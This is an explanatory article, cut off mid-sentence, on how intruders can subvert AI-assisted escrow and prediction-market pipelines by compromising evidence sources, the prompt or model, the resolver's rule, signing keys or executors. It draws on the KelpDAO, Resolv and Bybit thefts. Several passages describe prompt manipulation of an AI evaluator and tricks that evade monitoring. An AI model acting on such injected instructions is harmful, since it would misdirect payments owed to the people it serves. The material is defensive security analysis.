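# Compromised hosts and keys in AI-assisted decision pipelines: attestation, reproducible builds and hardware-secured signing

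## What is an AI-assisted decision pipeline, and what does an intruder gain at each point?

An AI-assisted decision pipeline is a chain of computers that uses an AI model's judgement to turn evidence into an action. The model reads documents or web pages and answers a question about them. Other programs turn that answer into an official decision and carry it out, often by moving money. Such pipelines suit construction disputes, freelance payments, insurance claims and bets on news events, because in each case somebody has to establish what happened before anyone pays.

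Besides asking whether the model in such a system judges well, security engineers worry that an intruder may take over one of the computers or cryptographic keys and replace a good decision before it reaches the bank. Their main defences are processors that report which program they are running (attestation), build processes that outsiders can repeat to check where a program came from (reproducible builds), and tamper-resistant devices that keep signing keys inside them (hardware security modules). Most of the well-documented break-ins, including those at LayerZero and KelpDAO, at Resolv and at Bybit, hit cryptocurrency systems that had no AI model. They are still relevant because AI pipelines use the same kinds of servers, keys and signatures.

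### Five stages and one shipment

Suppose a buyer owes a supplier $1 million for a shipment due by 1 June. The buyer puts the money into escrow with a neutral program. Their agreement names three sources: the port's arrivals register, the shipping line's tracking page and the warehouse's receiving log. If an AI model finds from these that the shipment arrived by 1 June, the program pays the supplier. Otherwise it refunds the buyer.

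The register, the tracking page and the log are the *evidence sources*. A service called the *resolver* fetches them and sends them, with a written instruction (the prompt), to the *evaluator*, which is the AI model and the computer that runs it. The evaluator returns a judgement, for example that the goods arrived on 30 May. The resolver applies the agreed rule to that judgement and sends the resulting decision, to pay, to the *signer*, a service that holds a secret key and attaches a digital signature. Finally, the *executor* checks the signature and moves the money. The executor might be a bank's payment system or a smart contract, a program that all the computers of a blockchain run in parallel and whose payments generally cannot be reversed.

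Each of these services runs on a *host*, which is a computer and its operating system. In a rented data centre, the host also includes the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. Whoever controls the host usually controls everything on it, including the programs, their memory and any key in that memory. Small systems often run several stages on one host, so a single break-in gives an intruder control of all of them.

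### Hashes, keys and signatures

The signer relies on hash functions, key pairs and digital signatures, which NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) defines for the US government. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. Nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash, so the hash identifies the file, and changing even one comma in the prompt produces a different hash. A key pair consists of a private key, which its owner keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The private key produces a digital signature on a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since.

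A public key does not identify its owner, so a trusted authority issues a certificate that ties the key to a named owner. The authority's own key may need a certificate too, which creates a certificate chain. NIST's *Certificate Chain* entry describes this as an ordered list in which each certificate after the first belongs to the authority that issued the one before it, and the last belongs to a root authority that the checker already trusts.

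In the escrow, the executor holds the signer's public key from the start. When the message "pay the supplier $1 million" arrives, the executor verifies the signature and pays. It cannot check whether the ship docked. A smart contract cannot repeat the model's work either, because the computers of a blockchain must all reach exactly the same result. According to *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (2025), identical AI set-ups may give slightly different outputs, which makes full verification on the blockchain infeasible. The executor therefore relies on the signature instead of checking the steps that led to it.

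### Who is building such pipelines

The shipment example closely resembles existing systems. Arc, a blockchain from the payments company Circle, publishes a sample application in which a client and a freelancer agree on criteria and the client locks digital dollars in a contract. The freelancer uploads the work, an OpenAI vision model compares it with the criteria, and the contract releases or refunds the money. The application's developer also controls the wallet that acts as escrow agent, so one operator runs several of the stages. Outside cryptocurrency, AAA-ICDR (2025), a large American arbitration body, offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. A human arbitrator revises the result if necessary, confirms it and issues the award, so a person fills roughly the signer's role.

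Traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi buy claims that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts trading at more than $1 billion on some days. Kalshi's staff decide whether the event happened. Polymarket sends disputed cases to a vote among holders of a digital token called UMA, some of whom may have bet on the answer.

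Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed an alternative in January 2026, in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Whoever creates a market would name the exact model, by its timestamped version, and the exact prompt, and commit both to a blockchain before trading opens. Traders could inspect the arrangement and stay away if they disliked it. At the end, the named model would run with the named prompt, and its output would decide who gets paid. Hall argues that a model owns no tokens and takes no bribes, and that traders can price in its errors if they know them in advance. Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles* sharpens the idea by requiring that the answer depend on the truth and the state of the world, and never on who has bet what. Committing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and the prompt in advance is one way to approximate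 this.

Hall considers two main routes for a manipulator, corrupting the sources and poisoning the model's training data far ahead of time, but leaves out the computers that run the model. A commitment on a blockchain records which model should run. Someone still has to run it on some host and report the result, and traders can't tell from the commitment alone whether the report came from the promised model. Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets* raised a version of this objection within about a week, arguing that AI judges help only if others can reproduce their decisions. Gensyn, which builds infrastructure for decentralised AI, has tried to make that possible with its Delphi platform, launched in April 2026. The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026) reports that the market's creator picks a model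 whose weights nobody can then change, and that anyone can rerun it and get identical output on different hardware.

Chainlink, whose network supplies outside data to blockchains, tested how well models judge when nobody interferes, using 1,660 outcomes from Polymarket markets with more than $100,000 in trading each. The system in *Empirical Evidence in AI Oracle Development* had one module that rewrote the question with explicit dates and context, a second that searched the web and collected the full text of the cited pages, and a third that reasoned from those pages to an outcome. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the answers matched the official outcome in 89.30% of cases, which leaves about 178 wrong. Accuracy was 99.7% for sports, 85.0% for cryptocurrency and 84.3% for politics. Most of the errors involved time, such as counting events within a month or working out which of two announcements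 came first. A shipment question falls somewhere in between, because a port register is a clear official source but can easily show estimated, actual and customs-clearance dates on the same page.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models do better. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 as tiebreaker. A human expert checked 100 of its results and found four errors. The questions differ from Chainlink's, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Designers can also let the machine decide only the easy cases. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested three inexpensive models on 1,189 Kalshi questions. Weighted voting got 83.43% right overall, but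 accuracy was 97.87% on the 47% of questions where all three models agreed with high confidence.

All of these numbers measure honest mistakes. An intruder chooses which decision goes wrong.

### What a takeover of each stage allows

An intruder who controls an evidence source can supply *false evidence*. Somebody who can edit the warehouse's log needs no access to the pipeline. The model reads the log correctly, the resolver applies the right rule and the signature is valid, but the money goes to a supplier whose goods are still at sea. Gensyn cites a Paris temperature market of April 2026 that depended on a single airport sensor, which someone may have physically tampered with. Naming three sources makes this attack harder, provided the rule requires them to agree.

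An intruder at the evaluator can leave the evidence genuine and change the prompt or the model, or overwrite the answer. An added instruction can be enough. *Decentralized Intent-Based Multi-Robot Task Planner with LLM Oracles on Hyperledger Fabric* (2026) describes simulating a malicious provider among four AI models that plan tasks for robots. An adversarial instruction added to one model's prompt made it include an unrequested photograph in every plan. In the escrow, an altered prompt might make the model accept an estimated arrival date as an actual one. The evaluator only answers the question it receives, so an intruder there can change "not arrived" to "arrived" but cannot, in a well-built pipeline, pick a new payee or raise the amount.

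An intruder gains more by compromising the resolver, because it holds *the rule*. They can move the deadline to July, accept one source where the agreement requires three, withhold the page that shows a delay, or ignore the evaluator. A real rule can be as simple as two numbers. In the prototype on Chainlink's *VeritasCRE* page, an answer with a confidence score of 90% or more settles the market automatically, a score from 60% to 89% opens a dispute period, and anything lower goes to a human vote. An intruder who lowers the upper threshold far enough can prevent both the dispute period and the vote.

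An intruder who controls the signer can obtain *an arbitrary signature* without needing any evidence, model or rule. The signed message can name any payee and sum that the executor will accept under that key. If the same key serves 500 escrows, all 500 are exposed, including those whose shipments nobody has yet asked about.

An intruder who controls the executor can make it skip the signature check or replace the stored public key with their own. If they replace the key, the executor's records will show a valid signature on every payment. On a blockchain, many computers run the contract, and breaking into one of them doesn't let an intruder do either. The nearest equivalent is to take over the account that can upgrade the contract, if there is one.

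### Copying a key or borrowing it, staying or striking once

An intruder at the signer can copy the key or use it in place, and defenders need to distinguish the two. An intruder who copies the key can sign from anywhere, even after being evicted from the signer's host, until the owners create a new key and get every executor to reject the old one. An intruder who uses the key in place sends requests to the signer, which may log them, and can do so only while they have access. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) treats as separate research questions whether an AI agent can use a key without extracting it and whether the surrounding checks stop a manipulated agent from signing something unauthorised. The distinction is little help to the buyer in the escrow, because one unauthorised signature is enough to lose the $1 million.

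Duration matters in a similar way. A persistent takeover has to survive restarts, software updates and audits, and if it changes many decisions, someone may notice the pattern. A takeover aimed at one valuable decision can last minutes and be hard to see in aggregate statistics. Flipping one of Chainlink's 1,660 verdicts would have changed the measured accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points. The reward can still be large. Liu and colleagues explain that in prediction markets, claims on the losing side trade near zero once the true outcome is clear, so a manipulator can buy them and then force the wrong settlement. At two cents each, $20,000 buys claims that would pay out $1 million. A monthly audit is a reasonable precaution against a persistent takeover, but stopping a one-time attack requires checking that very decision before the executor acts.

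### Who the attacker might be

How much an attacker has to break into depends on the access they start with. An *outside intruder* starts with no rights and has to find a software flaw, a stolen password or a careless employee. The *cloud operator*, meaning the company that owns the rented machines or one of its employees, already controls the hardware and the hypervisor, and may be able to read a customer's memory without logging in to the customer's system. The *pipeline's own operator* doesn't need to break in, because they have legitimate authority over the prompt, the rule and perhaps the key. Hall's worry about voters who bet on the questions they decide also applies to this operator. These categories describe levels of access more than particular people, since an outsider who steals an administrator's password gains the operator's powers.

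Designs for securing AI pipelines do not always cover every point an intruder could compromise. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed descriptions of the tools an AI model may call, but assumes that the attacker cannot reach the private key. It leaves insiders, fully compromised model hosts and malicious verification servers out of scope, and suggests remote attestation and splitting the signing power among several parties as remedies. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* also leaves out a compromised kernel, the core of the host's operating system.

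The last attacker is the *software supplier*, meaning anyone who writes or builds the operating system, a code library or the model file, or anyone who has broken into the supplier's machines. The attacker's malicious change arrives as an ordinary update, which the operator installs willingly. Approving software once gives little protection against later changes of this kind. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* describes a flaw known as MCPoison, in which a widely available programming tool kept trusting a configuration file by its name after someone had edited it. Once the operator had approved a harmless command, an attacker could replace it with a different one without triggering a new request for approval.

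## How far does separating roles contain a break-in?

If one company runs the whole escrow on one host with one administrator, one break-in is enough to steal the $1 million. Engineers therefore divide the powers among several machines and people, so that an intruder has to defeat more than one of them to move the money. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the underlying principles. *Least privilege* means giving each program or person only the powers that the job requires. *Separation of privilege* means that a dangerous act needs two parties to agree. The slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems* use the example of launching a missile. The same idea is usually called *separation of duties* when applied to staff. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice does not also approve its payment.

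### Dividing the five stages

The evaluator in the shipment example doesn't need a signing key to answer its question, so it should not have one. An intruder there can then falsify the answer but can't sign a payment order. The resolver needs only read access to the port's register. Whoever runs the signer should not control the account that can replace the public key stored in the executor.

The signer should not influence which documents count as evidence. This rule does little by itself, because an intruder who controls the signer can sign a decision that rests on no evidence. It starts to help when the executor also requires the resolver's signature, made with a different key, on the evidence and the decision, because an intruder at the signer then has only one of the two signatures. An intruder at the resolver is harder to contain. If the signer automatically signs whatever the resolver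 sends, that intruder gets both signatures by breaking into one machine. The signer therefore has to check something independently, for instance by fetching the port's register itself.

Roles should also be divided among people, so that whoever writes or installs new code on these hosts cannot also approve the installation. Otherwise an intruder with one stolen laptop can change the resolver's deadline, the evaluator's prompt and the signer's checks, even if the machines are carefully separated.

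### The arithmetic of thresholds

Designers can also divide a single role among several parties. Under a k-of-n threshold, a decision counts only if at least k of n parties approve it. Suppose that five companies each run a signer for the escrow, that the executor wants three signatures, and that an intruder controls any given signer with probability 5%, independently of the others. The chance that the intruder controls three or more is

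10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00116,

or about 0.12%. The three terms are the chances of controlling exactly three, exactly four and all five. With a single signer the figure would have been 5%, so the threshold makes a forged decision about 43 times less likely.

That calculation depends heavily on the signers being compromised independently. If there is also a 1% chance of an event that compromises all five at once, the total becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00116, or about 1.1%. Roughly nine-tenths of that risk comes from the shared event, and adding signers or raising the threshold hardly reduces it. The table applies the same made-up probabilities to four rules. Its last column gives the chance that an intruder controls enough signers to prevent any decision, excluding the shared event.

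| Rule | Chance of a forged decision, independent break-ins | The same, with a 1% shared cause | Signers needed to block a decision | Chance that an intruder can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-1 | 5% | 5.95% | 1 | 5% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 1.25% | 1 | 9.75% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 1.11% | 3 | 0.12% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 1.00% | 1 | 22.6% |

Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook because the signers look separate on a diagram. All five may rent machines from *one cloud*, whose operator controls every hypervisor. They may run *one binary*, so a malicious update or a software flaw reaches all of them at once. *One administrator* may hold the passwords to all five servers. They may all read *one data source*, so five honest signers will approve whatever someone enters in the port's register.

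Even if each signer consults its own evaluator, *one AI model* behind them all is also a shared cause of failure, because five copies of a model will tend to misread the same ambiguous page in the same way. Using different models helps only partly, since the three in Kota's test sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence. Saltzer and Schroeder's list already included the principle of *least common mechanism*, which is to keep the parts that everyone shares to a minimum.

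### Stopping a decision is easier than forging one

An attacker can block a decision by stopping n − k + 1 of the n parties from signing, which leaves fewer than the k required. That means three signers under a 3-of-5 rule and one under a 5-of-5 rule. The attacker doesn't have to break in, because flooding a server with traffic until it can't answer also stops it from signing. The last column of the table therefore probably understates the risk.

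The designers then have to choose what happens when too few parties respond. A system that *fails closed* takes no action, and the $1 million stays in escrow. One that *fails open* carries on with fewer checks. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults favours failing closed, because it allows an action only when permission is present. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* compares the principle to a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in.

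One of the parties may profit when the system fails closed. If the escrow contract refunds the buyer after 30 days without a decision, a dishonest buyer can get the $1 million back by knocking three signers offline for a month. It is safer for the contract to freeze the money at that point and bring in a person. The supplier still waits for payment, but the buyer can no longer get a refund just by causing the delay.

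### What The Update Framework does with separate roles

Software distributors dealt with many of these problems earlier, because anyone who can sign an update can run code on millions of computers. In August 2008, intruders broke into the server that signed packages for Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. At about the same time, others gained access to a signing system at Red Hat and obtained valid signatures on malicious copies of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines. Red Hat believed the key never left its special hardware, but this gave customers little protection because they had no secure way to learn that they should distrust the signed packages.

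In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) recount both break-ins and conclude that an attacker who can get arbitrary files signed is in the same position as one who has stolen the key. Their remedy was The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of the updater for the Tor anonymity network. They assumed that the attacker already holds at least one key and can answer the user's update requests, and asked how much damage the attacker could do.

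TUF splits the authority to publish an update among four roles, each with its own keys. The *root* role signs a list of which keys belong to which role and how many signatures each role needs. Its owners guard its keys most closely, using them as rarely as possible and keeping them *offline*, on machines with no network connection. The *targets* role signs the hashes of the update files. The *snapshot* role, which Samuel and colleagues called "release", signs a list of the current versions of those signed files, so that nobody can mix old and new ones. The *timestamp* role signs a short, frequently renewed statement of which snapshot is the latest. Its key must be on a connected server, where keys are most likely to be compromised, so the designers gave it almost no other power.

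Every signed file also carries an expiry date, as TUF's *Roles and metadata* explains. A user's computer stops accepting the file after that date, so expiry revokes old files even if an attacker intercepts every warning the owner tries to send.

Samuel and colleagues worked through what each theft would allow:

- With the timestamp key alone, an attacker can mount a *freeze attack*, hiding new updates from users until some other signed file expires.
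- With enough snapshot keys alone, or enough targets keys alone, the attacker can do nothing to users directly.
- To install malicious software, the attacker needs the timestamp, snapshot and targets roles together, or else enough root keys.
- If the thieves have fewer root keys than the threshold, the remaining owners can sign a new list that drops the stolen ones.

TUF can divide the work further by delegation. In a trial with Python's public library collection, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role, so a developer's stolen key could affect only that developer's libraries. The Uptane standard applies the same roles to software for cars.

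An escrow operator could borrow most of this. Five directors might each keep a root key in a separate safe, with any three of the keys needed to name the key that signs decisions. That signing key might expire after a month and each signed decision after an hour, so that an intruder who obtained a signed decision couldn't save it for later.

Samuel and colleagues also point out that separating roles achieves nothing if the same keys serve all of them. They add that if an organisation lets a server sign snapshots and timestamps automatically, the targets role may have almost full control over what users install, because the automatic signatures add no check. They also assume that the project's internal process for producing software is secure, so their analysis doesn't cover an attacker who corrupts the material before anyone signs it.

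### The KelpDAO theft of April 2026

On 18 April 2026, attackers took about $292 million from KelpDAO by corrupting the data that a signer read. KelpDAO issues rsETH, a token that represents ether deposited by customers. It ran a *bridge*, a service that locks tokens on one blockchain so that their owner can use them on another. Blockchains cannot read each other's data, so KelpDAO relied on a messaging system from LayerZero. In that system, a *verifier* looks up events on the first blockchain through *data nodes*, servers that supply its data, and signs a message if the tokens are locked. A contract on the second blockchain checks the signature and releases the tokens.

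The roles match those of the shipment escrow, except that the bridge had no evaluator. The data nodes supplied the evidence, the verifier was both resolver and signer, and the contract was the executor. The bridge accepted messages with the approval of just one verifier, which LayerZero Labs ran.

LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), which the security companies Mandiant and CrowdStrike helped prepare, dates the start of the attack to 6 March. The attackers tricked a developer on the data-node team into copying a malicious code repository, which installed two backdoors on the developer's laptop. The laptop's security software missed them. LayerZero required a second login factor, but the attackers harvested session keys, which prove that a user has already logged in. From 30 March they used those keys to explore the company's cloud. Between 16 and 18 April they reached two data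 nodes, on separate clusters in separate regions, and altered the software on both.

The altered nodes returned false data to the verifier and true data to everyone else. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), published the day after the theft, adds that the company's own monitoring also received true data and so detected nothing. The verifier also used data nodes belonging to outside providers, which the attackers had not compromised. The attackers began flooding those nodes with traffic at 16:30 UTC on 18 April, according to the final report's timeline, though the April statement put the flood between 17:20 and 18:40. The verifier's software treated this as an ordinary outage and switched to the nodes that still responded, which were the two altered ones.

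The attackers then presented a false message that somebody had locked 116,500 rsETH on a blockchain called Unichain. The verifier queried its two remaining nodes, received confirmation and signed. At 17:35 the contract on Ethereum released the tokens. According to OpenZeppelin, a company that audits smart contracts, the attackers deposited 89,567 of them as collateral with Aave, a lending service, and borrowed $190 million against them. CrowdStrike and Mandiant attribute the attack to North Korea with high confidence, and to the group behind the 2025 Bybit theft with medium confidence.

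KelpDAO paused its contracts within the hour. In *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*, yyctrader reports KelpDAO's claim that the verifier had by then signed two more forged transactions, worth over $100 million, and that only the pause blocked them. LayerZero Labs says in its final report that no other transactions were compromised. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless LayerZero Labs means only transactions that paid out.

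### Who chose a single verifier?

In its April statement, LayerZero held KelpDAO responsible, saying that it had recommended using several verifiers to every customer, that KelpDAO had chosen one anyway, and that the protocol had worked exactly as intended. KelpDAO replied on 20 April that a single verifier was LayerZero's own documented default. It added that the two teams had shared a channel since January 2024 and that nobody at LayerZero had specifically advised changing the default there. Unchained reports that an outside developer known as banteg checked the public code and found single-source verification in the quick-start settings for Ethereum and four other blockchains.

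The analytics company Dune examined the settings of about 2,665 active LayerZero applications. According to its figures, as reproduced by ForkLog, 47% required one verifier, 45% required two and about 5% required three or more. In early May, KelpDAO published screenshots that, it said, showed a LayerZero employee approving the arrangement.

LayerZero apologised on 8 May. The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) quotes it as saying that "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions, and that it had not policed what the verifier was securing. Ten days later, the final report added that the bridge had earlier required two verifiers and that its owner had reduced the number to one. KelpDAO seems to be right that the single-verifier setting was common and that LayerZero's examples encouraged it, but it did not simply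 inherit that setting.

The dispute matters beyond the two companies because a code review was unlikely to settle it in time. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) traces the exposure to two configuration values that smart contract auditors don't normally read: one required verifier and zero optional ones. A threshold protects an escrow only while someone keeps checking the threshold's current value and controls who can lower it.

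### Which separations held, and which were missing

Investigators found no sign that anyone had copied the signing keys, and LayerZero says least privilege kept the attackers out of the verifier's own machines. LayerZero Labs also kept the keys away from the service that submits signatures to the blockchain, so an intruder there could have delayed messages but not forged them. The attackers did not need the keys, however, because the verifier would sign whatever the two data nodes confirmed. By the standard of Samuel and colleagues, this gave them the equivalent of a stolen key, at least for messages about Unichain.

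The most obvious gap was the lack of a second verifier. OpenZeppelin and LayerZero Labs agree that a rule requiring two independent verifiers would have forced the attackers to deceive both. A second verifier that read the same two nodes would not have been independent and would have signed the same forgery. One that relied on the flooded outside providers would probably have had no data and signed nothing, which would also have prevented the theft.

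One developer's stolen session led to both data nodes, even though they ran on separate clusters in different regions with no direct connection. This is the "one administrator" case from the list of shared causes, and it is why the distance between servers is a poor guide to how many break-ins an attacker needs. LayerZero Labs has since removed administrator-level access from developers' ordinary credentials and now requires several people to review any change that widens someone's permissions.

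The verifier also failed open: when the outside nodes stopped responding, it carried on with fewer sources instead of stopping. If it had required at least one outside node to agree, the flood would have halted the bridge for an hour or so, inconveniencing customers but preventing the theft. LayerZero Labs now requires agreement among several sources that use a mixture of providers, hosting environments and locations.

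LayerZero has also stopped letting its verifier act alone for any application. The Defiant's *LayerZero Admits Mistake in 1/1 DVN Setup Tied to $292M Kelp Hack* reports that the default is changing to require agreement from all five verifiers, or all three on blockchains where only three are available. Any one verifier can then stop a forged message, but it can also block a genuine one by going offline. LayerZero is writing a second version of the verifier's software in a different programming language, which reduces the risk of relying on one binary.

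LayerZero raised the threshold for the keys that control its own contracts from 3-of-5 to 7-of-10, so a thief now needs seven signers and a saboteur trying to block signing needs four. Signers still have to keep their company role separate from their personal dealings. LayerZero disclosed that about three and a half years earlier, one of them had used the company's signing device for a personal trade. KelpDAO left for a rival system from Chainlink, which requires at least 16 independent operators, according to The Block's *Kelp DAO ditches LayerZero for Chainlink's cross-chain infrastructure following $292 million exploit*.

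### Could the data nodes have exposed the change?

In attestation, a processor signs a hash of the program it has loaded. This might have revealed the altered nodes if each node had run on such a processor and the verifier had refused to read from any node whose hash was not on an approved list, but that can only be inferred from how the attack worked.

The answer depends on which of LayerZero's accounts is right. According to the April statement, the attackers swapped the program files on the nodes. A swapped file has a different hash, so the verifier would have rejected both nodes once they loaded it, and the attackers would have needed another method. According to the final report, the attackers instead inserted their code into the memory of the genuine program while it was running, so a hash taken at start-up would still have matched the approved one.

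The later account deserves more weight, because Mandiant recovered pieces of the inserted code from files the program left behind when it crashed. Attestation at start-up alone would therefore probably have missed this attack. It might have worked on a sealed machine, where even an administrator cannot insert code after start-up. The attackers could then have used the stolen session to shut the nodes down or replace them with different ones, but a replacement would have had to report a new hash.

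## What does a hardware-secured key protect?

Owners of valuable keys keep them in special hardware because an intruder who controls a server can copy a key from its memory in seconds. Better key protection would not have stopped the KelpDAO attackers, who never accessed the verifier's keys.

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant computer, usually a card in a server or a box in a rack, that stores private keys and uses them on request. To set one up for the shipment escrow, the operator has it create a key pair. The HSM generates the private key with its own random-number generator, marks it as non-extractable and outputs only the public key, which the operator stores in the executor. The signer's software then holds only a label for the private key, and no command makes the HSM reveal the key. For backups, the HSM can encrypt the key so that only another of the owner's HSMs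 can decrypt it.

When a decision is ready, the signer's software logs in to the HSM, names the key and submits a message, such as "pay the supplier $1 million", or, more often, the message's hash. The HSM checks that this caller may use this key, computes the signature, returns it and logs the request. The log entry typically records the caller, the time and the key, which helps investigators, but it seldom shows what the message meant.

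An intruder who takes over the signer's host can't copy the key out of the HSM. But the HSM signs whatever an authorised caller submits, so the intruder can use the signer's credentials to get their own messages signed. If the HSM receives only a hash, it can't read the payment order, because nobody can recover a message from its hash.

### Certificates and cloud services

Buyers usually judge an HSM by its certificate under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Independent laboratories test each product, and the American and Canadian governments issue the certificates. The standard has four levels:

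- *Level 1* requires approved algorithms and production-quality parts, with no special physical protection. Ordinary software can qualify.
- *Level 2* adds seals or coatings that show if someone has opened the device, and requires operators to log in to a role.
- *Level 3* requires the device to erase its secrets if someone opens its covers, and to identify each operator individually. Private keys may enter or leave only in protected form, for example encrypted.
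- *Level 4* requires the device to detect an attempt to break in from any direction, and to withstand tampering with its voltage or temperature. Operators need more than one login factor.

A certificate covers a particular version of a device, but not who the owner has allowed to use the keys or what those people sign.

Many companies rent HSMs through a cloud key service. Amazon's service, AWS KMS, runs a shared fleet of HSMs certified at level 3. Customers send requests over the network, and Amazon's software checks each one against a *key policy*, a list of who may do what with the key. Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Security Specialist* explains that nobody has any permission on a KMS key unless a policy explicitly grants it. Some cloud services also offer cheaper keys protected only by software, so customers have to check which kind they are getting.

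When an organisation rents the hardware that holds its key, the key policy, which lists who can use the key, matters as much as the device. A thief can't reach the device in Amazon's data centre, but anyone who can edit the policy can add themselves to the list. Some services can restrict the release of a key to attested software, which shortens the list but doesn't help if that software accepts false instructions.

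### Keys that no single device holds

Threshold signatures protect a key by dividing it among several machines, so that no machine ever holds all of it. Suppose the private key is the number 7 and any two of three machines should be able to sign. A designer could choose the line y = 7 + 4x, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, and give the machines its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. Any two machines could then recover the key, because two points determine a line. The first and second would calculate 2 × 11 − 15 = 7. A single point reveals nothing about the key, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. To require k machines, designers replace the line with a curve that takes k points to determine. Real systems also use very large numbers and keep only remainders after division by a large prime.

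The machines can sign without ever calculating the 7. The main part of a Schnorr signature, a common type, is

s = r + c × key,

where r is a fresh random number and c is a hash that depends on the message. The first machine picks its own random number r₁ and outputs r₁ + c × 2 × 11. The second picks r₂ and outputs r₂ − c × 15. Their sum is (r₁ + r₂) + c × 7, which is a valid signature under the whole key. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026), in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise*, cite FROST, a two-round protocol of this type. FROST adds safeguards against participants who cheat. The machines can also create their shares jointly at the start, so that the 7 never exists in one place.

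They can also refresh the shares. If they add the line y = 3x, the shares become 14, 21 and 28, but the key is still 7. A thief who steals one share before the refresh and another after it has points from two different lines, which together don't reveal the key.

The executor receives one ordinary signature and doesn't have to handle it differently because several machines made it. In a *multi-signature wallet*, by contrast, each person has their own complete key, and a smart contract counts their signatures. Both arrangements make theft harder, but neither controls what the participants sign. Syed and colleagues point out that a quorum can still approve a malicious request if every participant trusts the same compromised approval service.

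### Resolv: 80 million tokens from two signatures

In March 2026, attackers took about $25 million from Resolv, a company whose USR token was supposed to be worth one dollar. Customers deposited digital dollars in a smart contract and requested new USR. A service on Resolv's servers decided how many tokens to issue and approved the number with a key in AWS KMS, and the contract then created them. In the escrow's terms, Resolv's service was the resolver and the contract was the executor.

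The security company Halborn notes that the contract never compared the number of new tokens with the size of the deposit. Crowdfund Insider's *Chainalysis Provides Insights After Resolv Hack, Highlights DeFi Security Risks* (2026) reports the analytics company Chainalysis's finding that the contract enforced a minimum but no maximum.

Rekt's *Resolv Labs* follows the company's post-mortem through the attack:

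1. The attackers broke into an outside project to which one of Resolv's contractors had once contributed. There they obtained a credential for the contractor's account on GitHub, a website where companies store their code.
2. The credential opened Resolv's code repositories. The attackers added a malicious build workflow, an automatic job of the kind that normally compiles and tests code. It collected credentials for Resolv's cloud account, and the attackers then removed their own access to the repository to hide their tracks.
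3. They spent several days exploring the cloud account. Several attempts to get signing rights over the key failed.
4. They then found a more powerful role that could edit the key's policy, and used it to grant themselves permission to sign.
5. On 22 March they deposited $100,000 and approved the creation of 50 million USR. A second deposit of $100,000 produced another 30 million.

Selling so many tokens drove their price down to 2.5 cents on one exchange within 17 minutes of the first transaction, so tokens nominally worth $80 million yielded only about $25 million.

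The attackers almost certainly used Resolv's key inside AWS KMS, although several accounts suggest that they stole it. CertiK, for example, writes that they gained access to a private key. But according to Resolv's post-mortem, as quoted by Index.vn (2026), the attackers modified "the key's access policy directly, granting themselves signing authority." Somebody with a copy of the key would not have needed that permission. AWS KMS also doesn't release private keys, so a copy could have existed only if Resolv had created the key elsewhere and imported it, and nothing in the published details suggests that. The HSM kept the key secret, but Resolv's contract would accept any number that came with a valid signature.

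Because the attackers used the key in place, they also depended on their access to Resolv's cloud account. Resolv's logs show them active there at 05:15 UTC. The company finished pausing its contracts at 05:16. By 05:30 it had cut off the stolen credentials, so the attackers could no longer use the key.

Resolv's monitoring raised the alarm about an hour after the first transaction. CertiK puts the second transaction about two hours after the first, so its 30 million tokens probably appeared about an hour after the alarm. The pause came about three hours after the first transaction, and Rekt attributes much of the delay to collecting the several signatures it required. A single key was enough to issue unlimited tokens. It would have been safer to require several signatures to issue tokens and only one to pause, because a mistaken pause does much less harm than a mistaken issue of tokens.

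### Bybit: a genuine approval of the wrong transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion in February 2025 even though several people had to approve each transfer, each with a key in a separate device. The exchange kept much of its ether in a *cold wallet*, whose keys stay off the internet. This multi-signature wallet, from a company called Safe, required at least three signatures. The signers prepared transactions on Safe's web page and approved them on *hardware wallets*, small devices that hold a private key and show a request on a screen before signing it.

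The break-in started at Safe. *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (The Hacker News, 2025) reports Safe's statement that attackers compromised a developer's laptop and hijacked login sessions to Safe's Amazon cloud account, which let them bypass the second login factor. Elastic, a security software company, dates the attackers' first access to 5 February. An archived copy of Safe's web page from 19 February already contains malicious code.

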